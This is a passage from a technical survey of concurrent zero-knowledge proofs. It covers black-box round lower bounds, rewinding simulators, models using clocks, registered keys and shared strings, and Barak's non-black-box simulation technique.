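These arguments do not extend easily to longer protocols. Suppose a session has k gaps and the attacker spreads the other sessions evenly over them. The simulator can rewind each session across a single gap, so it runs k + 1 gaps' worth of sessions, compared with k in a real conversation. With two gaps, its work triples each time the number of sessions doubles. For 1,000 sessions, that is about 3^10 = 59,049 units of work, which a computer can easily do.

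Canetti, Kilian and colleagues (2001), in *Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge Requires Ω̃(log n) Rounds*, made rewinding take more work by using a verifier V\* that refuses to answer most of the time. Before each answer, V\* applies a second hash function to the conversation so far and breaks off the session unless the result is 1, which happens with probability p = n^(−1/(2k)). A rewind helps the simulator only if V\* answers again. This takes 1/p attempts on average, and in each attempt the simulator has to handle all the sessions inside the gap again.

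For n = 10,000 and two gaps, p is 1/10. The work now grows about tenfold, instead of threefold, each time the number of sessions doubles. Ignoring constant factors, the simulator needs

W ≥ (1/p)^(log_k n) = n^((log_k n)/(2k))

units of work, which is about 10^13 in this case. For any fixed k, the exponent keeps growing with n, so the work eventually exceeds every polynomial. If the protocol has ten gaps and n is still 10,000, each level multiplies the work by only 1.6, there are four levels, and the bound comes to about 6. In general it becomes useless once k·log k is about as large as log n. That is why the theorem covers protocols with fewer than about log n / log log n rounds and no others.

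Because of the refusals, V\* gives all k answers in a session with probability only p^k = n^(−1/2), or 1/100 in the example, and the simulator might avoid the recursive work in sessions that V\* breaks off. Canetti and colleagues therefore replaced every session in the schedule with a block of n sessions, for n² sessions in all. Of the 10,000 sessions in a block, about 100 run to the end. V\* stops the whole interaction if it has broken off too many sessions in a block or if fewer than half of the remaining ones convince it. The simulator therefore has to complete sessions in every block and cannot skip the recursive work.

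The rest follows the four-round proof. A simulator that runs in polynomial time cannot obtain second answers in all the sessions it completes. With noticeable probability, at least one start reaches an accepting end although V\* answered only once at each point. A cheating prover that guesses this start can pass the start's messages to the real verifier. Refusals don't stop the cheating prover, because it evaluates the second hash function itself and can issue them without involving the real verifier. The simulator would therefore decide the problem by itself, because it produces accepting sessions for true statements and almost never for false ones.

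This was the first result to exclude a constant number of rounds for black-box simulation. It covers arguments as well as proofs, and it holds even if the simulator knows the order of the messages in advance. That order is the same for every protocol with a given number of rounds. Rosen notes that the theorem remains true even if an efficient test can distinguish the simulation from a real conversation with an advantage of 1/4. Much less was known about verifiers that always answer. His 2003 thesis excludes seven rounds for them, and he suggested the number of rounds needed for such verifiers as an open problem.

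### A preamble with many chances to rewind

For a while it was unclear whether any protocol was concurrent zero-knowledge for all of NP without extra assumptions about clocks or keys. Richardson and Kilian gave the first one in *On the Concurrent Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (1999). They put a preamble before an ordinary proof, which is unrelated to the statement T and serves only to help the simulator.

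1. The verifier commits to k random numbers v₁, …, v_k.
2. The parties go through k slots. In slot i, the prover commits to a number p_i, and the verifier then opens v_i.
3. The prover shows that either T is true or p_i = v_i for some i, without revealing which.

This is the either-or form that Feige, Lapidot and Shamir had used with a shared random string. An honest prover chooses any numbers and uses its witness for T. A cheating prover has to guess one of the verifier's numbers before seeing it. With 100-bit numbers and 20 slots, it succeeds with probability at most 20 × 2^−100.

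The prover might try to match v_i by copying or altering the verifier's commitment, as in a mafia fraud. Richardson and Kilian prevent this by using two kinds of commitment. The verifier's commitment hides v_i even from a prover with unlimited computing power, so the prover has no information about v_i when it commits to p_i. The prover's commitment cannot be opened in two ways, even by such a prover, so the prover cannot change p_i later.

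The simulator needs only one match. For example, a verifier might commit to 417, 52 and 880 in a session with three slots. The attacker starts 500 other sessions inside the first slot, none inside the second and 300 inside the third. The simulator handles the session as follows.

- In the first slot, it commits to an arbitrary number. The 500 sessions go by, the verifier opens 417, and the simulator goes on.
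- In the second slot, it again commits to an arbitrary number, and the verifier opens 52. The simulator goes back one step, commits to 52 instead, and lets the verifier open 52 again. The verifier has no choice, because its first message fixed the number.
- In the third slot, it commits to an arbitrary number.

In the final proof, the simulator uses the match in the second slot as its witness, and the verifier cannot tell this proof from one that uses a witness for T. The simulator has repeated only two messages, without repeating any of the 800 other sessions. Those sessions need their own matches, which the simulator finds separately and does not lose when it repeats the two messages.

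An attacker can start other sessions inside every slot, but if m sessions run at once and each has k slots, every session has at least one slot in which no more than (m − 1)/k other sessions start. Richardson and Kilian's simulator cannot predict which slot that will be, so each time it has to commit to a number, it first explores possible continuations in what they call look-ahead mode. It abandons a continuation if the verifier refuses to open its number or if too many new sessions start. Otherwise it obtains v_i, goes back and commits to that number. The messages it then sends in normal mode are final, because choosing between finished conversations could distort their distribution.

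Look-ahead is expensive. With 1,000 sessions, the simulator explores 100 × 1,000² = 100 million continuations for every commitment, and inside each of them it has to run a smaller simulation of the same kind. Its work is still polynomial if the smaller simulations shrink fast enough. With 32 slots, the number of sessions falls from 1,000 to 31 and then to 0, so there are only two levels below the top. With two slots, there are nine. In general,

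W(m) = poly(m) · W((m − 1)/k),

which gives about m^(log_k m). This is polynomial if k is at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, however small, but not if k is constant. A constant number of slots might still have been enough with a better simulator, one for which the factor poly(m) was just a constant. Rosen showed that this cannot happen with two slots, which make a nine-round protocol, unless the problem is in BPP.

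### Rewinding on a fixed timetable

Kilian and Petrank (2000), in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge in Poly-logarithmic Rounds*, reduced the number of rounds from n^ε to slightly more than log² n. Their simulator does not look for a good moment to rewind. It follows a timetable that depends only on the total number of messages. It divides the conversation into halves, runs the first half twice and then the second half twice, and treats each half in the same way. For a conversation with four verifier messages, it asks for them in the order

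1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4.

The simulator keeps the last run of each part and uses the earlier ones only to learn the verifier's secrets. Its work grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 1,000 sessions with 20 slots each, the verifier sends 21,000 messages, counting the opening commitments, and the simulator makes about 440 million requests. The attacker cannot cause more rewinding by choosing a different message order. Pandey, Pass and colleagues later reduced this quadratic overhead in *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge* (2008) by building protocols whose simulators take close to the time the verifier uses.

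A fixed timetable may not work for a particular slot, depending on the smallest section of the timetable that contains both of the slot's messages. If that section also contains the session's opening commitment, the second run uses a new commitment, so the simulator gets nothing useful from the first run. If it contains the start of the final proof, the simulator may need the secret before it has it. On each level of the timetable, only one section contains the opening commitment and only one contains the start of the final proof, so with d levels, at most 2d slots have either problem.

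The simulator also has a problem if the verifier refuses in the trial run and then answers in the run that counts. If the verifier answers in a given slot with probability a, this happens with probability (1 − a)·a, which is at most 1/4. The simulator can't solve this by keeping the run with the refusal, because its output would then contain more refusals than a real conversation.

If the sections for different slots do not overlap, the simulator's probabilities of failing at those slots can be multiplied together. Sections on the same level never overlap, so Kilian and Petrank needed many usable slots on one level. With 1,000 sessions and 840 slots, the timetable has 20 levels. At least 800 slots are usable, so some level has at least 40 of them, and the simulator fails in a given session with probability at most (1/4)^40, or about 10^−24.

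In 2002 Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai, and independently Rosen, showed that the same timetable works with far fewer slots. They concentrated on the sections that contain no other slot's section. There may be only a few of these, but the simulator usually runs them more than twice before it reaches the final proof. Suppose it runs one of them eight times with fresh coins, and the verifier refuses seven times and answers only in the last run, which the simulator keeps. If the simulator had swapped the coins of the third and eighth runs, the verifier would have answered in the third run and refused in the last. The simulator would then have been safe, since a real prover also stops when the verifier refuses. The coins that led to the answer were equally likely to be used in any of the eight runs, so the simulator gets stuck with probability at most 1/8.

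With several such sections, each bad set of coin tosses corresponds to a very large number of good ones, and no good set corresponds to more than one bad set. With k slots, the probability of getting stuck in a session is therefore at most 2^−(k − O(log n)). For 1,000 sessions and a failure probability of 10^−24, somewhat more than 100 slots would be enough, instead of 840.

The protocol in Rosen's thesis also changes what happens in the slots. As in Barak, Prabhakaran and Sahai's later non-malleable protocol, the verifier commits to a secret string σ and to many pairs of strings, where the two strings in each pair XOR to σ. In each slot, the prover sends k random bits, one for each of k pairs, and the verifier opens the string each bit selects. If σ = 1011, a pair might be 0110 and 1101. The honest prover sees only one of the two, which is random and reveals nothing about σ. The simulator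 rewinds the slot and sends different bits, so the verifier opens 1101 where it had opened 0110, and the simulator XORs the two to get σ.

The final stage runs n parallel copies of Blum's protocol for graph tours, with the bits of σ as the verifier's questions. A simulator that knows σ can prepare boxes for exactly these questions. In Richardson and Kilian's preamble, the simulator commits to different numbers than an honest prover would. Here it sends random bits just as the prover does, so its preamble messages have exactly the right distribution, which simplifies the proof. Rosen also uses this kind of preamble to turn other standard zero-knowledge protocols into concurrent ones, adding about log n rounds.

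### The remaining gap

The resulting protocol takes α(n)·log n rounds, where α can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2002) write in *Concurrent Zero Knowledge Proofs with Logarithmic Round-Complexity* that this is slightly more than a factor of log log n above the lower bound of Canetti and colleagues. For n = 2^64, log n is 64 and the lower bound's log n / log log n is about 11. Both results leave out constant factors, which could matter as much as this difference.

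The lower bound depends on no unproven assumption. The protocol is a proof if the verifier's commitments hide their contents perfectly or up to a negligible error. Constant-round commitments of the second kind exist if collision-resistant hash functions do. An argument with about as many rounds needs only one-way functions. In both versions the verifier holds secrets that it reveals gradually, so neither is public-coin, and Pass, Tseng and Wikström's bound of about √m rounds for m parallel copies does not apply.

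Both the lower bound and the protocols concern black-box simulators in a network without clocks or registered keys. In this setting, a protocol for NP that remains zero-knowledge for every polynomial number of concurrent sessions needs more rounds as the security parameter grows, unless NP is contained in BPP. Dwork and her co-authors had already obtained four-round protocols by limiting how far the parties' clocks can drift apart. The lower bound does not apply to Barak's constant-round argument, because its simulator reads the verifier's program, but that argument remains zero-knowledge only for a number of sessions fixed in advance.

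## Clocks, registered keys and shared strings as ways to fewer rounds (1998–2012)

The lower bound in Rosen's thesis assumes that the attacker can delay any message indefinitely and that the parties share nothing before the first session. Designers returned to a constant number of rounds by dropping one of these assumptions. Each change gives the simulator an advantage that a real cheating prover lacks.

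### Waiting on purpose

In 1998, Dwork, Naor and Sahai assumed that honest parties have clocks that run at roughly the same speed. Their condition uses two waiting times, α and β, with β at least as long as α. If one honest party starts a wait of α on its own clock, and another starts a wait of β at the same moment or later, the wait of β must end last, even if the first clock is the slowest and the second the fastest. If clocks may run up to 10% slow or fast, α = 10 seconds and β = 13 seconds satisfy the condition, because 10 seconds on the slowest clock take 11.1 seconds of real time and 13 seconds on the fastest take 11.8.

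Suppose the prover in the four-round protocol from the nested schedule starts a clock when each session opens and follows two rules. It abandons the session if the verifier has not revealed its questions within α, and it never sends its last message before β has passed. In the nested schedule, session C opens after session A and finishes before A's questions arrive. Under the new rules, C cannot finish until β after it opens, and by then A has timed out.

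When the simulator rewinds session A, it replays only the stretch in which A waits for its questions. Sessions that open during this stretch cannot finish in it, so the simulator can give them dummy boxes without learning their questions. It may still have to rewind sessions that opened before A, but it never has to redo a newer session just to rewind an older one.

The rules slow proofs down even when the clocks stay within their limits. The time α must be long enough for an honest verifier on a slow connection to answer, and every proof then takes at least β, even if the network could carry it in a tenth of a second. If a clock drifts outside the limits, the attacker can nest sessions again and the proof of secrecy no longer applies, but soundness does not depend on the clocks.

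Dwork, Naor and Sahai obtained arguments, and proofs with a weaker form of zero-knowledge. Goldreich, in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge With Timing, Revisited* (2001), showed that the five-round proof he had designed with Kahan stays fully zero-knowledge under the same kind of timing. He treated two extreme schedules separately:

- Any number of copies run in parallel.
- Any number of copies run over time, but only a fixed number are open at once. If at most three are open, the nesting can be only three deep, however many sessions follow.

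Goldreich combined the two treatments to cover every schedule the clocks allow. Roughly, sessions that open at almost the same time behave like a parallel batch, and the time-outs limit how many batches can overlap.

### Using the clocks only once

An online service that identifies the same customers every day would not want to delay every proof. In a second 1998 paper, Dwork and Sahai limited the delays to an initial phase between each prover and verifier.

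The construction starts from an imaginary trusted centre that gives every verifier a pair of encryption keys over a private channel. The verifier must use its public key for all its commitments. The simulator has to produce the whole conversation, including the centre's part, so it chooses the keys itself and can read every commitment as soon as it arrives. It therefore never has to rewind and can handle each session separately, whatever the order of the messages. Without a centre, a cheating prover could use such a simulator to fool a real verifier. The centre prevents this because the prover does not choose the verifier's keys and so cannot read its commitments.

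Their four-round argument for NP combines a coin toss with a one-message proof:

1. The verifier encrypts a random string and sends the ciphertext.
2. The prover sends a random string of its own.
3. The verifier reveals its string and the coins it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover XORs the two strings and sends a one-message proof that uses the result as the shared random string.

The simulator first makes up a shared string, say 0110, together with a fake proof that fits it. If it decrypts the verifier's string as 1011, it sends 1101, because 1011 XOR 1101 is 0110.

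Dwork and Sahai removed the need for the centre by having the verifier show that it knows its own secret key. The verifier generates its keys from a random seed and hides the seed in many pairs of strings, much as the verifier in Rosen's preamble hides its secret string. Its answers to one set of the prover's choices reveal nothing about the seed, but its answers to two different sets reveal it. The verifier also proves in zero-knowledge that its answers were consistent, so it cannot give answers that are useless for recovering the seed.

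The simulator gets a second set of answers by rewinding. The prover requires the first answers within α and declares the phase complete only after β, so no verifier that arrives during the rewinding can finish the phase before the rewinding ends. The simulator needs no secret to play the prover in this phase. Rewinding takes many tries if a verifier rarely answers, but then the simulator rarely has to rewind. If a verifier answers in one run out of 100, the simulator needs about 100 tries in that run and none in the others, which averages about one try per run.

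Once a pair has completed this phase, it can run any polynomial number of proofs with no deliberate delays. Different pairs can complete it at different times. The first phase requires only secure public-key encryption, and the four-round argument also needs trapdoor permutations.

### A barrier and a shared string

*On Concurrent Zero-Knowledge with Pre-Processing* (Di Crescenzo and Ostrovsky, 1999) gives a protocol that needs no clocks. It has three rounds of preparation and three rounds of proof. The parties do not need to know how many others there are or which statements they will prove later, and the attacker may interleave messages freely within each phase. But every preparation must finish before any proof begins.

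In the preparation phase, the prover and the verifier toss coins to set up the prover's commitment scheme. In a real session, the outcome is random and the prover can open each commitment in only one way. The simulator steers the toss to an outcome that lets it open each commitment either way, so it can answer any question in the proof phase without rewinding. It does not have to answer questions while it steers, because no proof is under way yet.

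The method works for proofs as well as arguments, and the arguments are perfectly zero-knowledge if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. But a customer who arrives after the first proof has started is too late to prepare. If the provers let the newcomer prepare anyway, an attacker can schedule other people's proofs during that preparation, and the security argument doesn't cover that schedule.

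In 2000, Ivan Damgård proposed having a trusted party publish one string for everybody. Such a string can set up commitments with a trapdoor that the trusted party destroys or never learns. The simulator generates the string itself, so it knows the trapdoor and never rinds. Anyone who keeps the real trapdoor can prove false statements to everyone who uses the string. Even if nobody keeps it, deniability suffers, because a verifier could not have produced a convincing record for the published string without the trapdoor, so the record may persuade others that the session took place.

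Registered public keys alone do not help public-coin protocols, but Pass and colleagues point out that Damgård's approach gives constant-round public-coin arguments if a certification authority vouches for the keys.

### Registered keys and resettable provers

In 2000, Ran Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced a much weaker form of registration called the bare public-key model. Each verifier puts a public key in a public file before the first session, and nobody checks the keys or who owns them. A faulty key can at most cause an honest prover to fail.

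They designed the model for a stronger attack than interleaving. A smart card gets its power from the reader, so a dishonest reader can cut the power and restart the card with the same random choices. Fiat and Shamir's scheme fails completely under this attack. In the earlier example with n = 77, Alice's secret was s = 10 and her random number was r = 12. Bob sends e = 0 and receives 12. He resets the card, sends e = 1 and receives 43. Dividing 43 by 12 modulo 77 gives her secret, 10.

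A protocol is resettable zero-knowledge if it leaks nothing even to a verifier that can reset the prover as often as it likes, in any number of interleaved sessions. The prover keeps a secret seed and computes its random choices by applying a pseudorandom function to the seed, the statement and the verifier's first message. After a reset, the prover therefore repeats its reply if the verifier repeats that message, and makes choices that look freshly random if the verifier changes it. The first message also commits the verifier to its later questions, so it cannot change a question while the prover's random choices stay the same.

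In the protocol of Canetti and his co-authors, the verifier first proves that it knows the secret key matching its registered key. The simulator rewinds this proof to extract the secret key, then uses it in every later session with that registered key. If 80 nested sessions use one key, the simulator has to extract only one secret, whereas the earlier simulator needed 2^80 passes for the nested schedule. This works only if the list of registered keys is closed. If the attacker could register new keys while sessions were running, it could use a different key in each nested session, and the simulator would again need exponentially many passes.

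### Soundness with a secret key

In an ordinary interactive proof, a cheating prover gains nothing from talking to several verifiers, because it can play the additional verifiers itself. It cannot do this if all the sessions use one verifier's secret key. Micali and Reyzin, in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model* (2001), showed that soundness then splits into four separate guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the cheating prover may do |
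|---|---|
| One-time soundness | Try each statement once |
| Sequential soundness | Run any number of sessions, one after another |
| Concurrent soundness | Interleave the sessions |
| Resettable soundness | Also reset the verifier, so that it reuses its coins |

For each guarantee but the last, they constructed a protocol that satisfies it and fails the next. The one that separates sequential from concurrent soundness adds three steps to an ordinary argument:

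1. The prover sends a message M.
2. The verifier signs M with its secret key and sends the signature with a random message M′.
3. If the prover returns a valid signature on M′, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise they run the ordinary argument.

An honest prover sends zeros in steps 1 and 3. If sessions run in sequence, a cheating prover cannot get a signature on M′, because the verifier has already signed M by the time the prover sees M′. With two open sessions, the cheating prover receives M′ in the first, pauses, and sends M′ as its own M in the second. The verifier signs it, and the prover returns to the first session with the signature.

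Micali and Reyzin did not find such an attack on the protocol of Canetti and his co-authors, which is sequentially sound, but they explained why its soundness proof does not extend to interleaved sessions. The proof turns a cheating prover into an algorithm that solves the hard problem behind the verifier's key. This algorithm does not have the secret key, so it has to fake the verifier's opening proof, which consists of k parallel copies and takes about 2^k steps to fake. The hard problem takes more than 2^(3k) steps to solve. With k = 40, the algorithm would solve it in about 2^40 steps, which is impossible because the problem takes more than 2^120. With four sessions in parallel, faking takes about 2^160 steps, so there is no contradiction.

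They also showed that a black-box zero-knowledge protocol with registered keys needs at least four rounds to be concurrently sound, unless the problem is in BPP. Three rounds are enough for one-time soundness, under a strong assumption about the RSA encryption scheme. In *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (2001), they gave a three-round protocol that is concurrently sound if the verifier keeps a counter and never uses a key more than a fixed polynomial number of times.

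### A puzzle for the verifier

*Constant-Round Resettable Zero Knowledge with Concurrent Soundness in the Bare Public-Key Model* (Di Crescenzo, Persiano and Visconti, 2004) achieved concurrent soundness in four rounds without a counter. Its protocol keeps the coin toss and one-message proof from Dwork and Sahai's argument but changes what the verifier proves. The prover sends a puzzle v = f(u), where f is a one-way function. The verifier then gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that it knows either its secret key or the solution u.

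An honest verifier uses its key as its witness. The puzzle matters only in the soundness proof, where the algorithm playing the verifier solves it by brute force and uses u instead. The algorithm no longer has to fake anything, so each session adds to its work instead of multiplying it. If a puzzle takes 2^40 steps, 1,000 sessions take about 2^50, far below the 2^120 that the encryption might withstand. A prover that convinces this algorithm of a false statement must have steered the coin toss without seeing the verifier's encrypted string, and the algorithm can use that prover to break the encryption. A dishonest verifier, limited to polynomial time, cannot solve the puzzle, so the simulator can still extract its key.

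The encryption must therefore resist attackers with far more than polynomial time. *Resettably-sound zero-knowledge and its applications* had already replaced that assumption with collision-resistant hash functions, but Di Crescenzo and colleagues note that the resulting protocol is only sequentially sound.

The secrecy proofs in this model were also easy to get wrong. Scafuro and Visconti (2012), in *On round-optimal zero knowledge in the bare public-key model*, found problems in the simulations for earlier concurrent and resettable protocols. Micali and Reyzin then withdrew their 2001 theorem that four rounds are enough for sequential soundness, which they now describe as "not known to be true". The criticism may also apply to the 2004 protocol, which Visconti co-authored. Scafuro and Visconti proposed a new four-round resettable protocol with concurrent soundness, which is a safer basis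 for the claim that four rounds are enough.

| Assumption | Rounds | Who must be trusted | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks in every session | 4 for arguments, 5 for proofs | Provers, to keep time within the limits | Secrecy in interleaved sessions |
| Clocks in a first phase | A constant number once, then 4 per proof | Provers, to keep time during that phase | Secrecy of later proofs |
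| Preparation before a barrier | 3 once, then 3 per proof | Provers, to start no proof before all preparation ends | Secrecy of proofs that overlap a preparation |
| Shared string | Constant | Whoever generates the string | Soundness against anyone with the trapdoor |
| Registered keys | 4 | Whoever keeps the file, to close it before the first session | Secrecy, if attackers can keep adding keys |
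| Registered keys with limited use | 3 | The verifier, to keep its own count | The guarantee of soundness beyond the limit |

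## Simulators that read the verifier's code (2001–2026)

Clocks, registered keys and shared strings reduce the number of rounds by changing the protocol's setting. In 2001 Boaz Barak changed the simulator instead, keeping a plain network with no clocks or set-up. He built a constant-round argument for NP whose simulator uses the verifier's program as a witness.

### The belief that black-box bounds were final

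*How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak 2008, the full version of his 2001 paper) points out that a simulator has two advantages over a cheating prover. It can rewind the verifier, and it has the verifier's program and coin tosses, which in principle determine the next question. Almost every known simulator used only rewinding.

The second advantage seemed useless. A verifier can compute its coins with a hash function written into its program, as V_h does in Goldreich and Krawczyk's proof. A simulator that only runs the program then cannot predict a question before sending the message that leads to it. To learn more from the program, the simulator would apparently have to reverse-engineer it, which cryptographers considered very hard or impossible. In the late 1990s, Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka had proposed a three-round argument whose simulator was not black-box,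 but it relied on an assumption close to assuming that reverse-engineering works.

Cryptographers therefore took a lower bound for black-box simulators as a sign that no simulator could beat it. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan write in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* (2004) that the 2001 result refuted this belief. They add that almost all applications need only ordinary zero-knowledge, so it rarely matters whether the simulator is black-box.

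### A random string with a short program

Barak sketches a simple protocol that works against verifiers whose programs are at most 2n bits long.

1. The verifier sends a random string r of 6n bits.
2. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable argument that either the statement x is true or some program shorter than 3n bits outputs r.

With n = 1,000, there are fewer than 2^3,000 programs shorter than 3,000 bits but 2^6,000 possible values of r. The probability that any of these programs outputs r is therefore below 2^−3,000, so a cheating prover cannot use the second option.

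When the simulator plays against V\*, however, r is the output of V\*'s program, and that program is at most 2,000 bits long. V\* may also use a long string of coin tosses, but the simulator can generate these from a 100-bit seed with a pseudorandom generator. The program, the generator and the seed together make a program shorter than 3,000 bits that outputs r. The simulator uses this program as its witness and does not need to analyze it.

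The protocol fails if V\* has a long auxiliary input. If V\* holds a million random bits and sends 6,000 of them as r, there may be no short program that outputs r. A longer r does not solve this, because the designer must fix its length before anyone chooses V\*.

### Committing to the program in advance

Barak's main protocol puts no limit on the length of the program. The prover must instead commit to the program before it sees r.

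1. The verifier sends a random hash function h.
2. The prover sends z, a commitment to the hash of a string of zeros.
3. The verifier sends a random string r of n bits.
4. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable argument that either x is true or it knows a program Π such that z is a commitment to h(Π) and Π outputs r when it runs on the input z.

An honest prover uses its witness for x in step 4. The simulator has no witness, so in step 2 it commits to the hash of Π, which is V\*'s program with V\*'s coins written into it. When V\* receives z and computes r, Π also outputs r on input z, however V\* computes it. The simulator can therefore complete step 4 without rewinding V\*, and it always runs in polynomial time, not just on average. Barak and Yehuda Lindell later proved that no black-box simulator for a constant-round protocol can always run in polynomial time unless the problem is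 in BPP.

A real prover also knows the honest verifier's program, but that program picks r at random after receiving z. Any program the prover commits to therefore outputs r with probability 2^−n.

The hash function complicates this argument, because many programs have the same hash, and the prover might look for a suitable one after seeing r. Suppose it succeeds with probability ε. Then for at least ε/2 of the hash functions, it succeeds with probability at least ε/2 over the choice of r. If we fix such a hash function and give the prover two random strings, r and r′, it finds a suitable program for both with probability at least ε²/4. The two programs must be different because they give different outputs on the same input z. But z commits to a single hash value, so both programs have the same hash, which makes them a collision. With ε = 1/10, this finds a collision for at least one hash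 function in 20, about once in 400 attempts, which contradicts the assumption that collisions are hard to find.

### Why the protocol needs its three tools

The hash function lets the simulator commit to a program of any length in a short message. V\*'s program, including its auxiliary input, may be longer than everything the parties send in the protocol.

Barak needs a universal argument in step 4 because V\*'s running time has no fixed limit either. With an ordinary proof for an NP statement, the designer would have to choose a polynomial limit in advance, and some V\* would exceed it. Barak instead allows Π slightly more than polynomial time. The universal argument keeps the verifier's work small, and the simulator's work depends only on how long V\* actually runs.

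It also has to show that the prover knows Π, because a program with the right hash and the right output may exist for every z and r. Soundness then relies on such a program being hard to find, so the protocol is an argument and not a proof.

Witness indistinguishability keeps V\* from telling whether the prover used the program or a witness for x. Barak first assumed hash functions that resist attackers that run for slightly more than polynomial time. He and Oded Goldreich then showed that ordinary collision-resistant hash functions are enough.

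### Why Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem does not apply

The protocol is public-coin and has a constant number of rounds, so Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem rules out a black-box simulator for it. The cheating prover in their proof runs the simulator and feeds it a live verifier's answer. This works because a black-box simulator behaves the same way wherever the answers it receives come from.

Barak's simulator can produce accepting conversations even for false statements, but only with a verifier whose program it has. A live verifier's r will almost certainly differ from the output of the program the simulator committed to, which would leave the simulator with no witness for step 4. A cheating prover therefore can't use the simulator to fool a live verifier.

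Barak notes that his simulator arguably doesn't reverse-engineer the verifier. It transforms the verifier's code to construct a proof about that code, but it never works out how the verifier chooses its questions.

The same trick breaks the protocol if a designer uses Fiat and Shamir's method to remove the interaction. Then r is the output of a public hash function H on the conversation so far, and a cheating prover can commit to a program that computes H. When the program runs on z, it outputs the r that the prover has to match, so the prover can "prove" any statement. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman later used Barak's work to construct a three-round protocol on which the method also fails.

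Barak, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Lindell used the protocol to build arguments that remain sound when a cheating prover can reset the verifier. A black-box simulator could not work, because a prover who can reset the verifier can do everything the simulator can, and so could run the simulator to cheat.

Some limits also apply to simulators that read the verifier's code. Barak and colleagues proved, under complexity assumptions that are unusual in cryptography, that no NP-complete problem has a two-round zero-knowledge proof in which the honest prover always succeeds. This holds even under the 1985 definition, which Goldreich and Oren's result did not cover. They also proved that a constant-round public-coin proof cannot remain zero-knowledge against resets unless the problem is in BPP. For arguments, they built a constant-round public-coin protocol that remains zero-knowledge up to a number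 of resets the designer fixes in advance.

### A number of sessions fixed in advance

The simulator described so far fails if V\* interleaves sessions. Suppose V\* receives z in session A, takes part in sessions B and C, and only then sends r in session A. V\* can compute r from the messages it received in B and C. These messages did not exist when the simulator committed to Π, so Π alone does not output r.

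Barak solves this by letting Π take a second input y, up to half as long as r. The simulator puts all the messages that V\* received between z and r into y, so Π can reconstruct V\*'s computation and output r. A cheating prover can also choose y, but one program has only about 2^(|r|/2) possible outputs for inputs of this length, so a random r is among them with probability about 2^(−|r|/2).

Barak uses an r of n⁴ bits to make room for y. The universal argument keeps each of the prover's messages below n² bits, even though it proves a statement about the much longer r. If the prover sends c messages in each of n sessions, V\* receives fewer than c·n³ bits, which is less than n⁴/2 when n > 2c.

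The designer therefore has to choose the maximum number of sessions before choosing the length of r. Suppose the prover sends 10 kilobytes in each session.

| | 100 sessions | 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's messages from all other sessions | 0.99 MB | 100 MB |
| Length of r in each session | 1.98 MB | 200 MB |
| Total length of r over all sessions | 198 MB | 2 TB |

With 100 times as many sessions, each session needs an r 100 times as long, so the total communication grows by a factor of 10,000. Barak did not try to optimise these lengths. An r longer than y by just enough bits to make a lucky match unlikely, rather than twice as long, would roughly halve the figures without changing how they grow.

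Messages that V\* received before z do not count towards the limit, because the simulator can write them into Π. But V\* can delay sending r for as long as it likes, so the designer has to allow for messages from every other session. If an attacker opens more sessions than the designer planned for, soundness still holds, but the simulator may have no y that is short enough, so the proof of zero-knowledge no longer applies.

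Lindell observed that the messages in y may come from other protocols, as long as their total length has a known limit. Nested sessions create no extra work for the simulator, because it produces each message once and never rewinds.

*Public-Coin Parallel Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Pass, Rosen and Tseng, 2011) gives a variant of Barak's protocol that remains zero-knowledge when any polynomial number of sessions run in lockstep. It has a constant number of rounds and needs only collision-resistant hash functions. Pass, Tseng and Wikström's theorem rules out black-box simulators for such a protocol.

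### Proofs about proofs

Barak pointed out that the messages in y can be long if they have a short description. The simulator generates all of the prover's messages, so its own program could serve as the description. The simulator could commit to a program that combines V\* with itself, and r would not have to grow with the number of sessions.

The problem is that the simulator's running time can grow exponentially with the number of nested sessions. In the innermost session, the simulator has to prove a statement about a computation of T steps. If that proof takes 2T steps, the proof in the next session must cover those steps too, and takes at least 4T. With m nested sessions, the last proof takes at least 2^m·T steps, the same growth that rewinding simulators face under the nested schedule. Chung, Lin and Pass, in *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero Knowledge From P-Certificates* (2013), note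 that even with a constant-factor overhead per proof, the simulator can handle only about log n nested sessions.

Adding rounds can avoid this growth. In 2013 Vipul Goyal extended Barak's approach to any polynomial number of concurrent sessions, using a polynomial number of rounds. The same year, Ran Canetti, Huijia Lin and Omer Paneth reduced the number of rounds to log^(1+ε) n for any ε > 0, assuming everyone shares one hash function. They spread the work over many slots, as Richardson and Kilian had done for rewinding. Both protocols are public-coin, though neither uses fewer rounds than the best black-box protocols.

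### Assuming that the verifier knows its secret

Another approach achieves a constant number of rounds by assuming that nobody can produce certain messages without knowing the secret behind them. In 2003, Pass built a constant-round protocol whose simulator needs more than polynomial time only to find an input that a one-way function f maps to the value y = f(x) sent by the verifier. If we assume that a verifier can only produce such a y by choosing x first, some efficient algorithm can extract x from the verifier, and the simulator no longer needs the extra time.

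In *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption* (2012), Divya Gupta and Amit Sahai used a different assumption of this type to convert constant-round protocols that are secure in one session into protocols that are secure in concurrent sessions.

Chung and colleagues object that assuming a suitable extractor exists for every attacker is very close to assuming that the protocol is zero-knowledge. The assumption also gives no way to find the extractor, which matters for deniability because a verifier cannot fake a record with an algorithm that nobody has found.

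### Certificates that the simulator can reuse

Chung and colleagues avoid proofs about proofs by using P-certificates. A P-certificate is a single short message showing that a particular program, run on a particular input for polynomial time, gives a particular output. Its length and checking time do not depend on how long the program runs. Once the simulator has a certificate for part of its computation, it can use the certificate in every session that depends on that part. The certificate must be a single message because the simulator would have to repeat an interactive proof in each session, and it must be short because reading a long proof could take as long as redoing the computation.

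The simulator has two parts. The first plays the provers and commits to a program that describes this first part together with V\*. The second watches the conversation and sends the first a certificate for each of V\*'s messages. Making the certificates takes the most computation, but because they reach the first part from outside, the program they describe never includes that computation.

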